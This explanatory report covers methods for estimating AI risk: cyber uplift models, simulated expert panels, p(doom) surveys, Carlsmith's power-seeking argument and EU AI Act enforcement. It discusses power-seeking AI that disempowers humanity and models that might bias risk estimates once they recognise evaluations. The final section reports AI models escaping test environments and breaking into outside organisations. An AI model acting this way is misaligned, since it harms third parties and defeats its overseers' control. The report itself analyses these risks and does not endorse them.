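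The range describes uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. If a few attacks cause most of the harm, experts who picture a typical attack will set the average too low. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate such risks and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### What the nine models found

The cyber study compared three situations: no useful AI, the best AI of autumn 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks.

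Murray and colleagues estimated that 2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to solve both benchmarks would raise it further. The largest increase from 2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs. The other increases did not follow the attackers' level of skill, so the results do not show that AI generally helps either beginners or professionals more. The researchers found no clear signs that AI would lead ransomware groups to move from small firms to large ones, and mixed evidence on whether it would lead attackers of infrastructure to choose larger targets.

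The team also calculated how much each factor contributed. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the invented example, the chance of success accounts for 41% of the uplift, attempts for 35%, the number of groups for 16% and damage per success for 8%. No single factor contributed most across all nine of SaferAI's scenarios, and the largest contributor in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because criminals who attack more often are more likely to attract police attention.

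AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimators said that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the decrease came from the shape of the ranges. Suppose that without AI a factor is most likely 10 and lies between 5 and 65. SaferAI's formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, gives 18.3. If an estimator then says that with AI the factor is most likely 12 and lies between 8 and 16, the average is 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by about a third because the second range is narrower and more symmetrical. The team found this pattern in its own results.

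The model's estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small businesses, the middle 90% of simulated results runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with 2025 AI, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that solves both benchmarks, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The earlier figure of $102 million is a product of best guesses and can't be compared with either range. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for setting priorities.

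The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI despite any safeguards and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The team justified them by noting that people could still get round safeguards on the best models and that attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The largest estimated increase is for phishing, the scenario that the indicators fit least well, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

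### Language models as estimators

The human panel covered one scenario, and language models supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight. SaferAI described five imaginary security experts with different backgrounds to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

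The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because the five characters were too similar. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because none of them had seen such a system. The simulated experts showed no such pattern.

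In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the idea on questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study.) They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark, showed simulated panels the other systems' scores, and asked the panels to estimate the missing one. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

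This is good evidence that language models can estimate scores within a familiar range, but weaker evidence that they can estimate risk from future AI. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels had been relying on prior information about particular systems. On one benchmark, the panels made their largest error when the hidden system was better than all the systems they had been given. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

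Simulated panels have the clear advantage that researchers can rerun them without having to reconvene human experts. A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three or four months. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts, they traced one systematic disagreement with the humans to an ambiguous question. They reworded it, ran the simulated panels again and got consistent answers.

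Jackson and colleagues raise a different concern, which is that AI models are estimating the risks of AI models. As models become better at recognising evaluations, their risk estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect without real outcomes to compare them with.

### A Bayesian network for setting thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from a developer's or regulator's decision about whether a risk has become intolerable. They reviewed the thresholds that AI companies had published and found that most describe abilities in general terms, such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift". Magic, a coding company, did give a number, a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert attacker to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that people can tell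 when they are approaching one, and they propose using a Bayesian network to do this.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that the probability of B depends on A, and a table for B lists that probability for each possible state of A. When someone learns the state of one variable, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

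Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if the chance of more than $1 billion in damage within a year exceeds 5%. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous skill. With the skill, the chance of such damage is 10%, and without it 1%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, which is below the limit. The developer then runs a test that a model with the skill passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the skill rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The chance of such damage then rises to about 7.2%, so the developer has to add safeguards. If the model fails, the chance of such damage falls to about 1.2%.

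SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to calculate damage from a benchmark score. To keep the number of estimates manageable, it left out dependencies needed to answer other questions, such as how success at one stage changes the odds at another. Jackson and colleagues would model more of the surrounding system, including defences, so that an assessor could see how much a better mail filter reduces the risk from AI-written phishing.

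A fuller network needs much more information. An event's table has eight rows if three yes-or-no conditions affect it, and 1,024 if ten do. Experts would have to estimate most of those rows from little data. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues compared the two proposals in a later paper based on a workshop of 22 experts. The leading advocates of both proposals helped write it, so it is not an independent review. Jackson and colleagues concluded that different decisions need different models. A model for setting a threshold has to show clearly which side of the limit a risk is on, while a model for choosing safeguards has to represent the causes of harm accurately.

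The participants also favoured comparing several models of the same risk. Estimated annual damage might be $50 million in one model and $500 million in another, but the same safeguard might prevent more damage than the alternative in both. A company could then choose the better safeguard with some confidence, but it still would not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### What the score leaves out

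Benchmark saturation limits SaferAI's approach. Once a model can solve the hardest task in a benchmark, more capable models cannot score any higher. The estimate for "saturated" AI therefore applies equally to a model that can only just solve that task and to one far beyond it. Assessors can extend the curve past that point, but they cannot use the benchmark score to place a new model on it. They will eventually need a harder benchmark and new expert judgements, which will cancel out much of the time saved by reusing the old ones.

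Even below that ceiling, the experts had to extrapolate. In 2025 nobody had seen an AI that could solve more than about an eighth of BountyBench, so estimates for the harder tasks were forecasts about systems nobody had observed. The experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers as the tasks became harder.

Correlation between factors is another problem, as it was for the failures of reactor parts. Suppose there are four factors, and AI has even odds of tripling each one or leaving it unchanged. If the factors vary independently, damage averages 16 times its original level, and the chance that all four triple is one in 16. If they always move together, damage averages 41 times that level, and the chance that all four triple is one in two.

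SaferAI's method allows for some correlation between factors, because a higher benchmark score can raise all of them at once. But it does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Modelling every such link would be laborious. The ransomware model's ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair would need evidence or another guess.

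The workshop participants thought many current risk models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. SaferAI chose its scenarios partly for how common they had been in the past, and the team accepts that this could exclude new kinds of attack. Such attacks can appear quickly. Jackson and colleagues cite a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

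Cybersecurity is also one of the easier fields for this approach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

### Checking the estimates against the world

Models of catastrophic AI misuse can't be checked against past events the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records, and people build them partly to avoid waiting for such events. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks instead. Researchers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, though this doesn't show whether the model is accurate. They can also run an experiment on a single stage of a scenario and compare the outcome with the experts' estimate.

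Ordinary cybercrime leaves records, but they are poor. In surveys by the security firm Sophos that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. Estimates of the share of victims who pay also differ, at about 30% and 56%. If AI had doubled the damage per attack over that year, this variation could have hidden the increase. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to estimate how much damage they would have done without it.

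Public databases also list newly found software flaws, but these counts are hard to interpret. In an invented example, the number recorded in a year doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, while attackers still exploit 2% of them.

The number of exploited flaws doubles from 200 to 400, but the number of known flaws also doubles, so the share exploited stays the same. Such figures would be evidence against both a forecast that AI would quickly let attackers exploit a much larger share of known flaws and a claim that nothing had changed.

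The number of recorded flaws and the share exploited would be much weaker evidence of damage, and neither is one of SaferAI's four factors. Criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Defenders might have found many of the extra flaws and could now repair them, so a higher count could partly reflect better defence. Attackers might exploit some of the flaws only a year later, and the count would omit any they had kept secret. Jackson and colleagues add that the usual databases do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit a flaw, even when other sources confirm that it did.

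A better test would compare a specific prediction with the number of attacks, their success rate and the losses. Murray and colleagues predict that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group should rise enough for security firms to notice. If there is no such rise, the estimate was probably too high. Even if there is one, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, including changes in the AI itself.

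## Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

SaferAI asked its experts about narrow quantities, such as the number of criminal groups using ransomware. Other researchers have asked directly how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, either by wiping out humanity or by permanently taking away people's control over their future. AI researchers call a person's estimate of this probability their "p(doom)". These estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

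### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could be rewarded after human extinction for having forecast it correctly, FRI tested paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the others' forecasts.

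In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these AI figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They oppose using such numbers in policy but think FRI's exercise was the best-run of its kind.

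Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when events won't soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI did make extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates, but this skill doesn't necessarily show that they understood AI.

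The format may also have been at fault. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Others would have preferred live calls instead of comment threads.

The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The median estimate of the tournament's experts could therefore be well above or below that of the whole field.

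FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their task was to find the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who used to work at FRI, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in worldview.

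### How the question changes the answer

Surveys reach many more people than a tournament can, but respondents spend only minutes on each answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey worded the question about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one version.

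| What might cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. But the second answer's median is twice as high, probably because the question's wording makes people imagine a particular scenario. Adding a deadline of 100 years, which should lower the probability, left the median unchanged. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

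Answers about timing were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year difference. The answers also depended on the question's format. Researchers who named the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being automatable gave a combined answer 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

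The choice between percentages and odds may matter most. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the probability of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. People asked for a percentage probably lean towards numbers between 1 and 99. An FRI employee expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median even tenfold, the median would be 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' original figure.

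Estimates also depend on who counts as an expert. Field found that many AI experts were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk a slightly altered version of Grace's first question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times that of the AI researchers, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Estimates from users of the forecasting site Metaculus were much closer to those of the tournament's AI experts. In March 2026, they gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated).

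In November 2025, FRI launched a panel of 339 experts, which it surveys about AI roughly every month. Because FRI surveys the same people each time, it can show whether experts are changing their minds, which is hard to tell from surveys of different groups.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave reasons for his estimate, which survey answers do not include, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. He considered AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power would help those plans. He estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

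| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
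| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to control an AI's goals completely, but he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before release and that companies would have good reasons not to deploy a system they did not trust. For the fifth step, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People could still contain systems that had done that much damage, and a disaster on that scale might provoke bans or international agreements.

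Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he entered low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also worried that very specific futures like the one he described rarely come true, and that most of the people he discussed it with already shared his concern.

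### Does multiplying many steps push the answer down?

Carlsmith's method may underestimate the risk, because people hesitate to give any single claim a probability close to 100% and a long chain of steps compounds that caution. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps and the right probability for each is 90%, which makes 53% overall. A cautious analyst who says 80% for each step gets 26%, about half the correct answer. With only two steps, the same caution would reduce the result from 81% to 64%. A long chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip one of its steps, and an analyst may forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened.

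The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that someone who is unsure about everything and gives each step even odds will estimate the probability of a six-step catastrophe at about 1.6%, whatever the steps are. The same person could make survival look unlikely by listing what it requires. In Soares's example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), so its probability is 22.5%. He recommends breaking down both outcomes and reconciling the estimates.

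Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen, so it makes sense to multiply their probabilities. An example is the prediction that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. A shorter argument can leave such requirements unstated without removing them. He also doubted that survival required everything on Soares's list, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

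He had already tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence against bias, because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Both men answered the same three questions, so the number of steps cannot explain the gap between 5% and 77%. On a logarithmic scale, which SaferAI also used for its cyber factors, more than half of that gap comes from whether power-seeking AI systems would overcome humanity, the last step, so the two disagree mainly about what powerful AI could do and how well people could stop it.

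### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that a government should be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes or similar events to count, so they have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths caused by AI so far would not help either, because the count would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

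A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI researchers have no comparable theory that relates a system's capability to the chance of losing control of it.

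The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, which can hardly show whether someone overstates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and the outcome of each of those is very weak evidence of who is better. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, F's average advantage is roughly 0.0001 points per forecast, while luck moves each score by about 0.3. Showing reliably that F is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

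A test that used only rare events would work much faster. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and F gives each a one-in-a-million chance, there is only a 5% chance that none happens if G is right. Evaluators can therefore find out whether someone generally exaggerates small risks, but they cannot assume that the result carries over to human extinction from AI, which has no set of similar events to test.

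Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

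Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote her reply, answered that critics make estimates too. Calling a risk "negligible" gives a probability in words, which different readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast. Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, it undermines their confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor used a number themselves, remarking that hers was about a thousand times too high for that label. That would put an optimist's estimate at around 0.015%.

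Officials who refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe still make a judgement about it, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $100 trillion disaster. Rejecting it on cost grounds makes sense only if that chance is below one in 5,000. Officials would therefore need to know only whether the probability was above or below that threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines how high a probability of doom society should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. However, plausible estimates often fall on both sides of such a threshold, and nobody knows whether the rule would halve the risk.

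Hickman also defends forecasts as a way of tracking change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor never disputed the value of doing that. It is a weaker argument for forecasting extinction from AI, because observers disagree about the warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and policies worth adopting even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

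### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), published by FRI, scores the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On the questions about AI's abilities, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

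Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also made larger errors in forecasting how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

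Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. FRI explains that simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

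The missed olympiad forecast does not show that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction was too low. An estimate like theirs combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. A forecaster who gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, would put the total at 0.5%. If the olympiad result convinced this forecaster that powerful AI was certain to arrive, the total would rise only to 1%. Carlsmith's 5.1% would rise to 7.9% under the same assumption.

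The two parts are connected, however. Carlsmith argued that if capability rises quickly, people have less time to learn from early failures and correct them. Someone who accepts this should also raise the second part in response to faster progress. A forecaster who badly misjudged AI's progress also has some reason to doubt their other beliefs about AI, but the results so far do not show which way to adjust. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

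The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it would be strong evidence that the superforecasters were wrong about timing, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Dark speculation

The tournament asked about catastrophes that people had already thought of. Others may be missing from every list, and Jackson and colleagues note that few methods exist for assigning probabilities even to scenarios that researchers have described in detail. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using two teams to address both problems. One team invents detailed catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each one is and what it would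 cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the teams then repeat the process.

The US government already asks insurers to do part of this. In its 2024 request for data on terrorism insurance, it described a car bomb exploding at a street corner in Atlanta and spreading radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, but they knew which buildings and employees they covered. The government did not ask them how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters also estimate this probability, which for AI is harder than estimating the losses.

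Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. They call it the Lucretius problem when analysts rely on experience and count only the first group. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can price them.

The pricing starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which catastrophes occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss up to time *t* is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe.

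In an invented example, scenario writers describe an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a region for weeks, and underwriters expect it once in 100 years at a cost of $50 billion. They expect a second scenario, in which a faulty model corrupts bank records, once in 400 years at a cost of $200 billion. Each scenario adds $500 million to the average yearly loss, for a total of $1 billion, whereas an estimate based only on past events would add nothing for either.

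Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to work independently, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is likely to overestimate its probability. They also want detailed stories that explain what causes each event and what might prevent it, partly because the detail can show that a disaster is implausible and so reduce excessive fear.

Detailed scenarios create a problem similar to the one with Carlsmith's steps. A bomb at a particular corner on a particular day has almost no chance of happening, but a radioactive bomb in some American city is much more likely. Underwriters who price only the exact scenario will underestimate the total risk. If they treat each scenario as a wider class of events, they may count the same disaster twice when two classes overlap.

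The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, since there are no past claims to base them on, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to them too. But critics can dispute a particular rate or loss and see how much the total changes, which they cannot do with a single p(doom). The method is better suited to disasters that cost billions of dollars than to human extinction, for which an insurer has no sensible way to estimate a loss.

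## The European Union's compute threshold and Code of Practice

A full risk assessment is expensive, so a law that requires one has to select which models need it before they are assessed. The European Union's AI Act does this mainly by the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) to train it.

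Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. A developer would need about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks to reach the EU's threshold, or about 13,000 at a more realistic 40% of top speed.

### The presumption and the duties that follow

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. If a model exceeds the compute threshold, the law assumes it has such capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after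 a warning from a scientific panel.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require this argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company that trained a model inefficiently with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might submit test results showing that the model is no more capable than others trained with a tenth as much compute. If the Commission has designated a model individually, *Article 52* lets the developer request a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

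The Commission can change the compute threshold without revising the whole Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls the figure an "initial threshold" and recommends adding benchmarks. The text of 27 July 2026 still contained the original figure of 10²⁵.

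Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the computers that store them. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this.

### The Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, so developers may comply by other means. Developers that sign it write a general safety framework and then apply it to each model.

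Signatories to the Code start by identifying risks. They must examine four that the Code names: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. For each risk, they test the AI model, build a risk model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a cell in a risk matrix or a description in words.

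The Code requires risk modelling to be "state of the art" but does not specify which methods meet that standard. One developer might run a simulation like SaferAI's, another might fill in the spreadsheet for probabilistic risk assessment, and a third might draw a bow-tie diagram. All three could claim to comply, but their results would be hard to compare. The vague wording has an advantage over a fixed number because the standard rises as methods improve. But regulators have to establish what the state of the art is before they can fault a developer's risk model, which is hard while the newest methods are immature.

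Signatories next decide whether each risk is acceptable by comparing it with risk tiers. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, these tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and fixed in advance. A developer is supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Fixing the tiers early stops a developer from loosening its limit when a finished model exceeds it, but developers decide how much risk to accept and can choose a loose limit at the start.

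In a hypothetical example, two developers test their models on the same set of programs with hidden security flaws. The first sets its critical tier at finding 50% of the flaws, and the second at 90%. If both models find 70%, only the first developer needs stronger safeguards.

The Code also makes forecasting part of the assessment. Signatories estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any of their existing ones, and state their assumptions and uncertainties, so that safeguards are ready before they are needed. A template framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section for these estimates, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

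Such forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. If the next tier is three doublings away, a developer has nine months to prepare when the measured ability doubles every three months, 12 months when it doubles every four, and 18 months when it doubles every six. A few test results from successive models could fit all three rates.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

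The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

By then the office had difficult cases to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported a similar incident in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* by the journalist Joana Soares (2026).

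*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

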